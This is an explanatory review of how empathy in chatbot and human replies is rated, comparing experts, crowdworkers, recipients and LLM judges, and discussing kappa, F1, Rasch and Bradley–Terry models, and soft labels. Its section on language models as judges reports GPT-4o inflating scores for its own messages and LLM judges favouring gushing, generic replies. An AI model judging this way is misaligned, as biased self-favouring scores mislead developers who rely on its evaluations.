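Kumar and colleagues compared crowdworkers and LLM judges with their three communication experts. They checked how closely the crowd's average score and the LLM's score for each conversation matched the experts' median score. The LLM figures come from Gemini 2.5 Pro, because the three models they tried performed similarly. The table gives weighted kappa for six of the 21 questions and the median across all 21.

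| Question about | Experts with each other | LLM with experts | Crowd with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical support | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Encouraging elaboration | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Understood | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Emotional reactions | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Relevance | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Dismissing emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Median of all 21 questions | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

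The preprint's discussion section puts the crowd's median at 0.20, but the 21 values in its table have a median of 0.33.

The LLM's 0.60 doesn't mean that it outperformed the experts. It was compared with the median of three experts' scores, which is steadier than any one expert's, so a fourth expert compared with that median would probably have exceeded 0.58 too. The LLM's prompt also explained the researchers' view of empathic communication and included three examples with expert scores, which gave some indication of how these particular experts rated responses.

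Contrary to the medians, the crowd came closer to the experts than the LLM did on relevance and emotional reactions. The LLM did badly at judging whether a reply dismisses the person's emotions, which is probably the fault a developer would most want it to catch.

Crowdworkers gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In one conversation, a supporter told someone with a problem at work, "Yea, we all wish things were different..." The experts considered this dismissive because it treats the person's trouble as something everybody goes through. One of four crowdworkers agreed. The other three thought, respectively, that the line validated the person's emotions, encouraged the person to say more, and showed understanding. In 48% of the conversations that the experts found dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding, while the experts never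 disagreed with each other in this way.

Kumar and colleagues suspect that lay raters give credit for good intentions. Crowdworkers may also have put in less effort. Lack of training doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because the EPITOME crowdworkers received up to an hour of training, yet their agreement with experts on explorations was only 0.51, compared with 0.76 among the experts.

However, some of the crowdworkers' apparent mistakes may be correct. In an EPITOME conversation about loneliness, a crowdworker highlighted "I reconnected with an old friend" as evidence that the reply showed understanding. The experts chose "Being alone is difficult", and Kumar and colleagues present the crowdworker's choice as a lapse. But EPITOME's guidelines count mentioning a similar experience as understanding, and the crowdworker had trained on those guidelines while the experts had not.

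### Whose scores match the recipient's

Agreement with experts is a good standard only if the experts are right about what they are judging. One of the four collections, Perceived Empathy, allows a partial check. People recorded themselves describing a complicated personal situation, received a reply, and rated it on the six questions about things like feeling understood and validated. Kumar and colleagues compared these ratings with third-party ratings of the same replies. Median agreement with the recipients was 0.33 for the crowd and 0.11 for the experts. The experts agreed with each other fairly well on the same questions, at 0.55 to 0.65, but their shared view mostly differed from the recipients'.

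One explanation is that experts apply a theory of good support that recipients don't share. An expert might mark a reply down because the writer brought up their own divorce, while the recipient was glad to hear from someone who had been through one. If this explanation is right, crowdworkers are better stand-ins for recipients, and a chatbot tuned to expert scores could please mainly experts.

Kumar and colleagues also raise the possibility that recipients and crowdworkers both score too generously. A recipient may feel rude giving a 2 to a stranger who took the trouble to write. The two groups' scores would then agree because of a shared bias, and the experts' franker scores would be mistaken for errors.

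Weighted kappa can't separate these explanations, because it falls when raters differ in strictness as well as when they differ in judgement. Suppose recipients rate three replies 5, 6 and 7. An expert who rates them 3, 4 and 5 ranks them in the same order but gets a kappa of 0.25. A crowdworker who rates them 6, 5 and 7 reverses the first two but gets 0.50. Strictness alone might therefore account for much of the experts' low kappa.

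However, generosity alone can't explain the crowd's kappa of 0.33, because a crowdworker who gave high scores regardless of the reply would have a kappa near 0. The crowd and the recipients must have favoured some of the same replies, either because they shared a sense of which were better or because the same features led both groups to be generous.

The evidence is also limited to at most 50 replies, all by human writers, and the six questions overlap so much that they provide little more than one comparison. Even 0.33 is a weak match, so a crowd score is a poor guide to how any one recipient felt.

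A first step would be to compare how each group ranks the replies, which removes differences in strictness. A better test would give recipients two replies to their own message, one that experts prefer and one that crowdworkers prefer, and let them choose in private. If recipients scored both replies highly but chose the experts' favourite, that would support the idea of a shared bias, whereas choosing the crowd's favourite would count against the experts' theory.

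Some indirect evidence favours the experts. Kumar and colleagues suggested that people who seldom write highly empathic messages may also fail to recognise them. Their later study suggests otherwise. People often felt empathy without expressing it, and lay readers' choices between pairs of conversations suggest that they share at least part of the experts' theory, though these readers weren't recipients.

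### What recipients know and what their ratings include

Suh and colleagues collected recipients' ratings under conditions close to ordinary use. Over about four weeks, 109 employees of a large technology company each brought at least five of their own problems to one of four chatbots. Of the 695 resulting conversations, 44% were information tasks, 30% personal issues and 26% work issues. After each conversation, users rated every turn, then rated the conversation as a whole from 1 to 5.

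Users rated conversations with at least one poor turn 0.66 points lower overall, after the researchers adjusted for the chatbot, the topic, and the user's mood, age, gender, personality and attitudes to AI. By comparison, the best-rated chatbot, a version of GPT-4 instructed to be empathic, beat the other three by 0.35 to 0.47 points. The link between poor turns and low overall ratings could run in both directions, because users rated the turns only after the conversation ended, and those who finished annoyed may have marked earlier turns down. Still, a study that averages third-party scores for single replies could miss the link entirely, since nine good replies and one bad one average out to good.

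Users also differed widely in how they scored. Everything the researchers measured, including the presence of a poor turn, explained about 29% of the variation in overall scores. Adding the user's identity raised this to about 50%. So roughly a fifth of the variation came from lasting differences between users that their age, gender, personality and attitudes didn't explain. Some users may be stricter or want something different from a chatbot.

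Users' comments show how much a rating can depend on things they never typed. One user opened with "simple steps to adopt", meaning a kind but firm leadership style, and the chatbot replied about adopting a child. A third-party rater would probably have found the reply reasonable. The same user marked a chatbot down for not offering videos, though the user had never asked for any. Such a score is a correct record of whether the user felt understood, but it is weaker evidence that the chatbot did something wrong, because nobody could have told from the conversation what the user wanted.

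Recipients' ratings are expensive too. In Suh and colleagues' study, each participant earned $50 to $100, and 42 of the 151 people who started didn't finish. The researchers also left 23 conversations out of the dataset they shared because these were too sensitive or too hard to anonymise.

### Asking raters to imagine being the recipient

A cheaper alternative is to ask third-party raters to put themselves in the recipient's place. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tried this in a small pilot for *EMPA*, which tests chatbots in long conversations with simulated users, each of whom has a detailed life history. They wanted to know whether EMPA's automatic scores tracked what a real person would feel. They gave annotators a card describing a simulated user's main worry, character and state of mind, to study until they could respond as that person. The annotators then judged whether each turn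 would make them, as that person, feel understood and supported.

The annotators disagreed substantially. Many couldn't imagine lives far from their own, such as that of an elite climber, someone with a rare disease, or a person with deep self-loathing. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the ratings had turned into "stereotype-driven role-play". The annotators' values and daily moods also affected their scores, so the same person's standards drifted over time. The researchers decided not to use the ratings as a standard for testing small changes in EMPA's scores.

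The paper doesn't report the size of the disagreement, and its simulated users were deliberately difficult. Raters might do better with the mother's message, since many people have sat up with a sick child. But the pilot gives reason for caution about any question that asks how a reply would make someone else feel, because telling raters to take the recipient's point of view doesn't give them the experience they need to do it.

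### Profession, age and culture

Professional experience doesn't always make raters more consistent. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, Kokita, Haruna and colleagues (2026) asked 15 physicians, 15 nurses and 15 lay people in Japan to rate written answers to 15 questions from intensive-care patients and their families in three invented end-of-life cases. Each question had one answer written by a physician, one by ChatGPT, and one ChatGPT draft revised by a different physician. Raters didn't know which was which. The table gives the median empathy scores out of 5.

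| Raters | Physician | ChatGPT | Physician revising ChatGPT's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians and nurses | 3.2 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| Lay people | 3.0 | 3.3 | 4.1 |

The professionals and the lay people both clearly preferred the revised drafts, by similar margins, but individuals within each group agreed poorly. The intraclass correlation, which is near 1 when raters give each text the same score and near 0 when a score depends mostly on who gave it, was 0.283 for the professionals and 0.282 for the lay people. The professionals agreed even less on medical validity, where the correlation was 0.116.

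Years of working with patients didn't make these professionals more consistent judges of empathy than lay people. The experts in the study by Kumar and colleagues agreed with each other much more, perhaps because they had studied empathic communication, but that study also used different texts and questions. Either group would have been adequate here for a study that only needed to know which type of answer scores higher on average.

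The comparison is limited because it had only 15 lay raters, and they weren't relatives of dying patients. All the raters also saw the three answers side by side, which may have exaggerated the differences.

Clinicians and patients may disagree more when they are rating the clinician's own empathy. Randhawa and colleagues cite research in which patients' ratings of their clinicians' empathy often differed from the clinicians' ratings of themselves. They also cite research in which clinicians missed 70% to 90% of the opportunities to show empathy in conversations with patients. The researchers therefore hired lay annotators to stand in for patients, even though such annotators can miss medical cues.

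Evidence on age and gender is patchy. Suh and colleagues found no detectable difference between men's and women's overall ratings. Users aged 36 to 45 seemed to react more strongly to a poor turn, and their ratings fell by about a further 0.59 points, but this was one of many comparisons and the finding needs replicating before anyone relies on it.

These studies provide almost no evidence about how culture affects ratings. The raters in the intensive-care study read Japanese text, the annotators in the study by Randhawa and colleagues were from Pakistan, and Suh and colleagues studied English conversations at one company. No study had people from different cultures rate the same replies, so any difference between the results could come from the texts or the questions. If a chatbot serves several countries, it is safest to recruit raters in each.

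### When a language model is the judge

*Reading between the lines* (2026) reports that LLMs, using only the meaning of the words, match or exceed people in empathic accuracy, which is how well they can tell what someone else feels. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, the LLM tended to agree with the experts on the questions where the experts agreed with each other. Agreement among experts, measured by kappa, had a correlation of 0.67 with the LLM's agreement with experts, compared with 0.17 for crowdworkers. Matthew Groh told Kellogg Insight, in *Can AI Help Humans with Empathy?* (2026), that "LLMs as a judge are only as reliable as the framework is".

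The conversations in that study all had human supporters, but most people who use an LLM judge want to score replies written by LLMs. In *The Biased Oracle*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 write messages telling patients about a diagnosis, then had both models rate all the messages for empathy from 1 to 3. The two judges' scores correlated at less than 0.5. GPT-4o scored affective empathy about 0.3 points higher than Claude did, a large gap on a three-point scale, and it inflated the scores of its own messages relative to Claude's.

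The study's apparent findings also depended on which model was the judge. With GPT-4o as the judge, messages to children and older adults scored about 2.8 to 3.0 for affective empathy, while messages to middle-aged patients scored 2.1 to 2.6. With Claude as the judge, the difference between age groups wasn't significant. A researcher who had used only GPT-4o might have reported that the models write less warmly to middle-aged patients.

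LLM judges may also overrate emotional language. Zhang and colleagues replaced 98 replies with gushing but empty ones, full of platitudes, motivational slogans or psychological jargon. An LLM judge without a detailed rubric scored the replacements 1.65 points higher on average than the originals, and lower in only about a quarter of cases. With a rubric that required evidence for each mark, the replacements scored lower in 86% of cases, although the average drop was small. The result needs some caution because the paper attributes the same figures to a direct LLM judge in one place and to a measure of emotional strength in another.

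Predicting how recipients felt is harder still. Suh and colleagues gave GPT-4o the text of 672 conversations and asked it to predict the users' own empathy ratings on a five-level scale. It chose the right level 49% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. Constant guesses would have done about as well, because 90% of the ratings were "good" or "very good". Always answering "very good" would have been right 47% of the time, and always answering "good" would have come within one level 97% of the time. The predictions are a poor substitute for asking users, though they did carry some information, with a rank correlation of 0.37 with the users' ratings.

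The choice of test cases also matters. Randhawa and colleagues compared GPT-4o with their two annotators on whether a patient's question calls for empathy, but only for the 820 questions where the annotators had agreed, which were presumably the easier ones. GPT-4o's agreement with the annotators on these questions (kappas of 0.61 and 0.66) was higher than the annotators' agreement with each other (0.52 and 0.40), which also counted the questions where they disagreed.

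### How F1 scores hide good and bad judges

Many studies of LLM judges treat the experts' median score as the correct answer and report an F1 score. For a given label, precision is the share of replies given that label that deserved it, and recall is the share of replies deserving it that received it. Then:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An LLM judge that rates too generously can still get a high F1 when most replies are good. If experts label nine replies out of ten "empathic" and one "not empathic", and the LLM labels all ten "empathic", its F1 for the "empathic" label is 0.95 (precision 0.9, recall 1), even though it missed the only bad reply and its kappa is 0.

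F1 can also badly understate how well a judge agrees with experts. If experts give four replies 1, 3, 5 and 7 on a seven-point scale and the judge gives 2, 4, 6 and 6, no score matches exactly, so F1 is 0. Weighted kappa is 0.88, because the judge was never more than one point off.

Both problems affect real results. When Kumar and colleagues scored their experts this way, the average F1 was 63.9 out of 100 for EPITOME's three-point questions and 32.0 for Perceived Empathy's seven-point questions. By weighted kappa, however, the experts agreed more on Perceived Empathy (mean 0.60) than on EPITOME (0.46). F1 was lower for Perceived Empathy mainly because seven options give experts more opportunities to choose close but different ratings.

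Some researchers avoid this by splitting the scale into "empathic" and "not empathic", but then the result depends on where they split it. In one comparison between an expert and the crowd on whether a reply would make someone feel accepted, F1 ranged from 45 to 94.7 depending on the cut-off. The higher figure alone would suggest that the two nearly always agreed. A report on an LLM judge should therefore give weighted kappa between the judge and experts, weighted kappa between pairs of experts, and the average scores from the judge and the experts, which would reveal any inflation.

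### Matching the rater to the purpose

Only ratings from recipients can support a claim that people feel understood by a chatbot. Recipients differ so much that recruiting more of them is usually better than collecting more conversations from the same few. They should rate whole conversations as well as single turns, and a comment box helps separate what the chatbot did from what the user hoped for but didn't mention.

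Crowdworkers are well suited to judging how a general audience will read a text, such as a standard message a clinic plans to send to thousands of patients. Because crowdworkers tend to give high scores, their ratings are more useful for comparing two versions than for deciding whether either is good enough. They should resemble the intended readers as closely as possible.

Experts are the best choice for detecting specific faults, such as dismissing someone's feelings, and for training counsellors in a particular method. Their expertise has to be in communication. An experienced intensive-care nurse may know what families ask and still rate replies no more consistently than anyone else.

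An LLM judge makes sense when there are too many replies for people to read, for example when a developer tests every new version of a model. The judge should come from a different developer than the model it is judging, and it needs a rubric and some examples with expert scores. Before relying on the judge, the developer testing the model should compare its scores with human ratings of replies from the same chatbot, including some that are dismissive and some that are effusive but empty.

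A larger project can combine these kinds of raters. The developer of a health chatbot might have an LLM judge score every reply, experts score a few hundred, and users rate their own conversations. The replies most worth reading in full would be those that users rated highly and experts rated poorly. In some, experts will have applied a rule that users don't care about, and others will be like the reply that told the mother she was right about the amoxicillin.

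## Combining ratings from people who disagree

When raters disagree, the result can depend on how a researcher combines their scores. Suppose five readers score two replies to the mother whose daughter has the flu. One reply opens with "You're such a devoted mum". Three readers love it and two find it patronising, so it gets 5, 5, 5, 1 and 1. A plainer reply gets 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4. Both have a mean of 3.4, but the median, or middle score, is 5 for the "devoted mum" reply and 3 for the plainer one. If a score of 4 or more counts as empathic, a majority vote labels the "devoted mum" reply empathic and the plainer one not empathic, each by three to two.

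Depending on the method, the same ten scores can therefore produce a tie or a clear win for a reply that two of the five readers gave the lowest possible score. Each method fits a different explanation of why people disagree.

| Method | When it makes sense |
|---|---|
| Mean | Raters make random errors in both directions, and the steps on the scale are equal |
| Median | Most raters roughly agree, and a few are far off |
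| Majority vote | There is one right label, and most raters find it |
| Correction for leniency | Raters prefer the same replies but use higher or lower scores |
| Pairwise model | Raters share one ranking and depart from it by chance, mostly when two replies are close |
| Keeping every score | The disagreement may itself be worth knowing about |

One careless rater can't move a median far, but a median is crude when there are few raters. For example, scores of 5, 5, 1 and 1 have a median of 3, which nobody gave. Majority vote suits questions of fact better than perceived empathy, because a rater who felt patronised hasn't made a mistake.

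### Correcting for strict and generous raters

Suppose a generous rater and a strict rater would score replies X and Y like this:

| | X | Y | Rater's mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generous rater | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Strict rater | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |

Suppose a strict rater whose scores average 2.5 and a generous rater whose scores average 4.5 both prefer response X to response Y. If only the strict rater scores X, giving it 3, and only the generous rater scores Y, giving it 4, the raw scores rank Y first. Subtracting each rater's average gives X a score of 3 − 2.5 = +0.5 and Y a score of 4 − 4.5 = −0.5, which ranks X first, matching both raters' preference.

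The two means have to come from other replies that the raters scored, since a rater who has seen only one reply has a mean equal to that score. The correction also works only if those other replies were about equally good for both raters. If the raters are equally strict but one happened to get replies from a better chatbot, the means for the raters of X and Y could again be 2.5 and 4.5, and the scores for X and Y could again be 3 and 4. In this case Y is better, and subtracting the means wrongly puts X first. Because the numbers are identical in both cases, the researcher can't tell from them whether the raters differed in strictness or the replies differed in quality. Assigning replies to raters at random makes this problem less likely, and having everyone score a few of the same replies lets the researcher check for it.

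Subtracting each rater's mean also removes the overall level of the scores. A rater who gives every reply a 1 and a rater who gives every reply a 5 both end up with all zeros. Corrected scores can therefore show which chatbot did better, but not whether either did well. If recipients each use only one chatbot, their means reflect that chatbot as well as their own generosity, so the correction may remove the difference the study is meant to measure.

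The many-facet Rasch model is a more careful version of the same idea, and researchers often use it for exams that human examiners mark. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies the model to five-point ratings of summaries, and the same equation would work for empathy:

log odds of the higher of two neighbouring scores = quality of the response − severity of the rater − severity of the question − threshold between the two scores

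If the right-hand side equals 1 for the step from 3 to 4, the rater is about 2.7 times as likely to give a 4 as a 3. For a rater who is one unit stricter, the right-hand side is 0 and the two scores are equally likely. Each step has its own threshold, so the steps needn't be equal. The researcher estimates all the terms together, so a rater who happened to get good replies isn't mistaken for a generous one, as long as other raters scored some of the same replies.

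*Rating the Raters* (2026), which applies the model to hate speech ratings, explains that the model depends on invariance, meaning the scale has to work the same way whichever raters, texts and questions a researcher picks. Applied to empathy, the model therefore assumes that raters have no lasting differences in taste. If one reader always prefers sympathy and another always prefers practical help, a single severity figure for each can't describe how they disagree.

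*Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that a rater's severity may not be constant either. A rater might be generous about replies to bereaved people and strict about replies to someone complaining about work. Severity can also drift during a session, and scores can depend on what the rater has just read, so an ordinary reply may look cold after ten gushing ones. Some raters use the whole scale while others stay between 3 and 4, and subtracting each rater's mean doesn't remove that difference. Newer versions of the model have extra terms for some of these habits, but estimating them takes more ratings from each person.

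### Whether raters prefer the same replies

Correcting for leniency makes sense only if people who give different scores still prefer mostly the same replies. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) report such agreement in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, where they used human ratings to check automatic empathy scores. For each question, GPT-4o wrote an empathetic reply and a colder one with similar length and practical content, and GPT-4o-mini wrote a short neutral one. Three to five people scored each reply from 1 to 5, and the researchers used the median as its human score. The raters differed widely in their average scores and in how much their scores varied, but they generally scored the empathetic reply above the other two.

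The study's design makes this weaker evidence than it sounds. To prevent direct comparisons, the researchers showed each participant at most one reply to any question, so no participant ranked two replies to the same question. The ranking comes from comparing the median ratings of two small groups, which is also the problem with X and Y. If three strict raters score the empathetic reply and three generous raters score the colder one, the colder one can get the higher median. The researchers also used GPT-4o to write replies that differed in empathy, and an automatic check removed pairs in which the difference didn't show. Raters might agree less about ordinary replies from two competing chatbots.

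Some pairs were still close. In one, a user has packed all the kitchen utensils and has no fork for a takeaway. The empathetic reply acknowledges the frustration and tells the user not to be too hard on themselves. The colder reply begins, "These things happen to everyone." Some readers would find that reassuring, though the experts in Kumar and colleagues' study considered a similar line dismissive.

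As a judge, GPT-4o matched the human order in 98.7% of comparisons between the empathetic replies and the short neutral ones. Between the empathetic and colder replies, agreement fell to 57%, and to 50% on everyday questions like the one about the fork, which is no better than guessing. Shi and colleagues attribute the lower agreement to LLM judges' difficulty with subtle differences, but unreliable human medians would produce the same pattern. Asking the same people to score both replies, some time apart, would help separate the two explanations.

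### Turning pairwise choices into a ranking

Pairwise comparisons avoid the leniency problem, but the researcher still has to combine the choices, usually with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each chatbot or writer a strength:

probability that A beats B = strength of A ÷ (strength of A + strength of B)

If readers prefer A to B three times out of four, A's strength is three times B's. If they prefer B to C two times out of three, B's strength is twice C's. The model then predicts that A will beat C six times out of seven, even if nobody has compared A with C.

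This prediction can fail when readers want different things. Suppose three readers rank a reply that comforts, a reply that advises and a reply that asks questions:

| | Favourite | Middle | Least liked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 | Comfort | Advice | Questions |
| Reader 2 | Advice | Questions | Comfort |
| Reader 3 | Questions | Comfort | Advice |

Two out of three readers prefer comfort to advice, two out of three prefer advice to questions, and two out of three prefer questions to comfort. The model gives all three replies the same strength, as it would if the readers had no preference, even though each reader has a clear favourite.

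*HEART* (2026), a benchmark for emotional support, uses Bradley–Terry ratings to compare people with LLMs. It contains 300 unfinished conversations between a person seeking support and a supporter. In 20 of these, an LLM rewrote the seeker's messages to make them hostile or resistant to help. Three people and a range of LLMs each wrote the supporter's next message. Human judges then saw two messages without knowing who had written them and chose the one that continued the conversation more naturally and empathically. The human judges had no rubric, but the LLM judges did.

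Human judges agreed with each other on 79.5% of comparisons, and LLM judges agreed with them on 78.7%. These figures may not be directly comparable because, according to the methods section, the second measures agreement between the majority of LLM judges and the majority of human judges, and a majority is steadier than one person. If every comparison were equally difficult, a person who agreed with any one other judge 79.5% of the time would agree with the majority of five others about 87% of the time. The LLM judges may therefore fall short of human performance by more than 0.8 percentage points.

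Agreement between humans and LLMs fell to 61.3% on ambiguous cases, defined as comparisons in which the five human judges had no clear consensus and the LLM judges had no clear winner. The low agreement is partly a result of this definition, but the figure is still a warning that a high average can come mostly from easy comparisons.

### What a HEART rating means

HEART reports strengths on a scale like the one for chess players, where the average is 1500 and a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. GPT-5 came first with 1611.8, and the entry called "Best Human" got 1510.0. The gap is 101.8 points, so:

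probability that GPT-5 wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−101.8 ÷ 400)) ≈ 0.64

On this scale, a 100-point gap means judges should prefer GPT-5's message to the human one about 64% of the time. A particular person could easily prefer the human message, even though the gap looks large in a ranking.

The paper's win rates don't fit these ratings well. GPT-5 won 85.9% of its comparisons, but a rating of 1611.8 implies about 66% against an average opponent. The win rates come from LLM judges, and it is unclear whether the ratings come from human choices, LLM choices or both. The researchers also weighted each choice by how strongly the judge preferred the winner, on a scale from one to five. This brings back some of the problem that pairwise comparison avoids, because judges who habitually report strong preferences count for more than cautious ones.

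The paper is also inconsistent about ties. Its methods section rules them out, but its results include 17.4% ties in comparisons between people and LLMs, with judges preferring the LLM in 46.8% and the person in 35.8%. Judges probably could declare a tie, since that would explain the reported Fleiss' kappa (a chance-corrected measure of agreement among several raters) of 0.673. Agreement of 79.5% gives a kappa of about 0.67 if judges use three options in the proportions above, but only about 0.59 if they choose equally often between two.

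The number of human judges is 15 in some places and eight in another, and the number of LLMs is 16 or 18. One caption describes the human judges using the rubric, which contradicts the main text. In the methods section, "Average Human" refers to the highest-scoring of the three human messages in each conversation. If "Best Human" means the same thing, a typical person's message would score below 1510.0.

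Some of the researchers work for Hippocratic AI, which makes the second-placed model, Polaris 4.0 (1604.0). Hiding who wrote each message protects individual choices from favouritism, but favouritism could still affect the choice of conversations or the instructions to writers. An independent team would need to repeat the study before anyone relied on small differences near the top of the ranking.

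### Errors that averaging doesn't remove

Adding raters reduces only the errors that differ from one rater to the next. Suppose crowdworkers score a reply one point too high on average, and their individual scores vary around that level with a standard deviation of 1.5. The expected squared error of their mean is:

shared bias² + variance ÷ number of raters = 1 + 2.25 ÷ number of raters

The error is 3.25 with one rater, 1.75 with three, and 1.02 with a hundred. It never falls below 1 because every rater's score includes the same extra point.

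Kumar and colleagues found that averaging didn't make crowdworkers' ratings as reliable as the experts'. On 17 of the 21 questions, the crowd's scores agreed with the experts' less than the experts agreed with each other, as measured by weighted kappa. However, the crowds were too small to test averaging properly. Each EPITOME reply had only one crowdworker, so there was nothing to average, and each Empathetic Dialogues conversation had two. Perceived Empathy had two to four per reply, and Lend an Ear had two to eleven, with a median of three. The crowd was less reliable than the experts on all 15 questions in Perceived Empathy and Lend an Ear, but some of that gap is probably random error that a larger crowd would reduce.

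Shared bias probably explains much of the rest, since crowdworkers tended to score higher than experts. In the EPITOME conversations, crowdworkers found strong signs of understanding in 50% of replies and experts in 20%. A researcher could subtract a bias that added the same amount to every score, but a bias that depends on the reply is harder to remove. Raters who give credit for good intentions will overrate a clumsy but well-meant reply and may score a skilful one about right, so subtracting a fixed amount would make the skilful reply's score too low. Calling the crowdworkers' higher scores an error also assumes that the experts are right, and the recipients' own ratings leave some doubt about that.

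Panels of LLM judges have a similar weakness. In *HEART*, judges from three developers agreed with each other on 85.9% of comparisons, more often than they agreed with people. When they disagreed with people, they tended to favour warm messages that would fit almost any conversation, such as "I'm really sorry you're feeling this way." Averaging the three judges' ratings would give steadier scores but would not remove this shared preference.

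### Keeping the disagreement

Most raters can judge a message differently from the people who will receive it. Suppose a clinic tests the sentence "You're so brave" on 100 people. Eighty-five find it kind, while the other 15, who have long-term illnesses and have heard it many times, find it patronising. The sentence is kind by both the median rating and the majority vote, but if the clinic's patients all have long-term illnesses, it could offend most of them. Recruiting another thousand raters from the same population would only make the researchers more confident in the wrong answer.

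One alternative is to use soft labels, which record the share of raters who chose each answer. Öhman and Koufakou (2026), in *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation*, tried this with three annotators who marked the emotions in 1,677 short passages of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. For the sentence "He was gone and the old man felt nothing", two annotators chose sadness and one chose surprise, so the soft label is two-thirds sadness and one-third surprise. The study's hard label marks both emotions as present because at least one annotator chose each.

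The researchers then trained a small language model on each kind of label. The version with hard labels did better on F1, which scores yes-or-no decisions (0.616 against 0.589). The version with soft labels gave probabilities closer to the annotators' split, with an error of 0.577 against 0.681. Each version did better on the measure that resembled its training, so neither is better for every purpose. The evidence comes from one novel and one training run. For empathy, though, a prediction that 60% of readers will find a reply empathic seems more useful than the label "empathic" alone.

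Even soft labels don't show why people disagreed. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli, 2026) gives an example in which two-thirds of annotators choose fear and one-third choose anticipation. One annotator could have seen both emotions, another only fear, and the third neither. Or two could have seen only fear, and the third only anticipation. The shares are the same in both cases, but the annotators offer competing readings of the passage only in the second.

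Much of the disagreement in the Hemingway data followed a pattern. The two annotators who labelled most of the book chose the same first emotion for 42% of passages, but shared at least one emotion for 62%. When one chose anger, the other chose disgust 2.4 times as often as usual. The third annotator labelled only 184 passages. Counting the unlabelled passages as "no emotion" made this annotator seem to disagree with almost everything. On the labelled passages, agreement with the other two was about five times higher, although the other two also agreed with each other more than usual on those passages.

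Öhman and colleagues also used a dataset with intensity ratings from 0 to 3 to separate disagreement about whether an emotion is present from disagreement about how strong it is among people who agree that it is present. Disagreement about presence varied a lot between emotions and was highest for fear and anxiety, while disagreement about strength varied much less. Nobody in these studies rated empathy, but the same distinction would easily apply to it. An average of 3 on a five-point empathy scale could mean that everyone saw a little understanding in the reply, or that half saw none and half saw a great deal. In the first case a developer might add detail to the reply, but in the second they would need to find out why half the raters saw no understanding in it.

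Researchers can check for such patterns only if they keep the individual scores. Öhman and colleagues recommend storing each annotator's original ratings under a consistent anonymous identifier and recording blanks separately from negative answers. An empathy study should also record the order in which each person saw the replies, so that researchers can detect drift in the ratings. It should include relevant facts about the raters too, such as whether they have the illness that a message discusses. With those records, the clinic could have seen that the 15 people who disliked "You're so brave" were the most like its patients.

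## What in a response raises empathy ratings

AI-written replies usually get higher empathy ratings than human ones when raters don't know who wrote them, regardless of how researchers combine the scores. In *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025) reviewed 15 studies that compared AI models with health workers on messages from real patients. In 13 of the studies, at least one model scored significantly higher than the health workers. Both exceptions involved dermatologists. All the raters were third parties, such as clinicians, students, or patients standing in for the person who wrote the message.

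The health workers may have been short of time, and they weren't chosen for their empathy. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) gave the AI stronger competition in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*. They wrote ten short first-person accounts, five about good experiences and five about bad ones, and had ChatGPT reply to each. For the first two of their four experiments, ten people recruited online wrote replies, and a panel picked the five most compassionate writers. For the last two, five volunteers at a Toronto crisis line wrote the human replies. In total, 556 participants compared pairs of replies, one human and one AI, and scored each for compassion from 1 to 5.

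The AI replies received an average rating of 4.08 in both the first and third experiments, compared with 3.50 for the selected writers in the first and 3.47 for the crisis responders in the third. Participants who didn't know who had written the replies preferred the AI's to the crisis responder's 74% of the time. The AI's lead was smaller when participants knew who had written each reply.

This was a weak test of crisis counselling. The volunteers had trained to support callers by phone, where they can use their tone of voice and ask follow-up questions, but here they each wrote a single message to an imaginary stranger. Their replies scored no higher than those of the selected amateurs, so their training may not have helped with this task.

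### What a standardised difference means

Howcroft and colleagues pooled the 13 studies that had usable figures. (These aren't the same 13 that favoured AI, because they include one of the dermatology studies.) All of them tested GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which newer models have since replaced. The AI's lead was 0.87 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.54 to 1.20. Researchers use this measure, the standardised mean difference, to combine studies with different rating scales:

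standardised difference = (AI mean − human mean) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, analysed how 641 people rated relationship advice by GPT-4 and by human writers. GPT-4 averaged 4.08 out of 5 for seeming to detect the other person's emotional state, and the human writers averaged 3.56. The standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around their average, was about 1.04, so the gap of 0.52 points is a standardised difference of 0.50.

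A standardised difference of 0.87 means that a randomly chosen AI reply would outscore a randomly chosen human reply about 73% of the time. Howcroft and colleagues describe the difference as roughly two points on a ten-point scale, which is correct only if the standard deviation is about 2.3 points.

A second estimate is smaller. *AI-Generated Empathy* (Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies of how people perceive empathy from AI and from humans. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author with the review, gives the review's pooled difference as 0.54 from 19 comparisons, all of which favoured AI. At that size, the AI reply would be rated above the human one about 65% of the time.

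The two estimates may differ partly by chance, since 0.54 is the lower end of the interval around 0.87. The human writers also had different tasks. According to APS Observer's *Teaching*, in the most common design in the review by Ong and colleagues, people reply to a short account of someone who needs support, and other people rate the replies. Those writers presumably know they are meant to be supportive, while a doctor answering a question about a blood test may think the job is to explain the result.

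Researchers also divide by different standard deviations. In the first experiment by Ovsyannikova and colleagues, the gap was 0.58 points, close to the 0.52 in the advice study, yet they report a standardised difference of 0.73 instead of 0.50. They averaged each participant's scores over ten replies before comparing them. Averages vary less than single scores, so the divisor was smaller and the result larger. The gap in points is therefore also useful for judging how much better the AI replies seemed.

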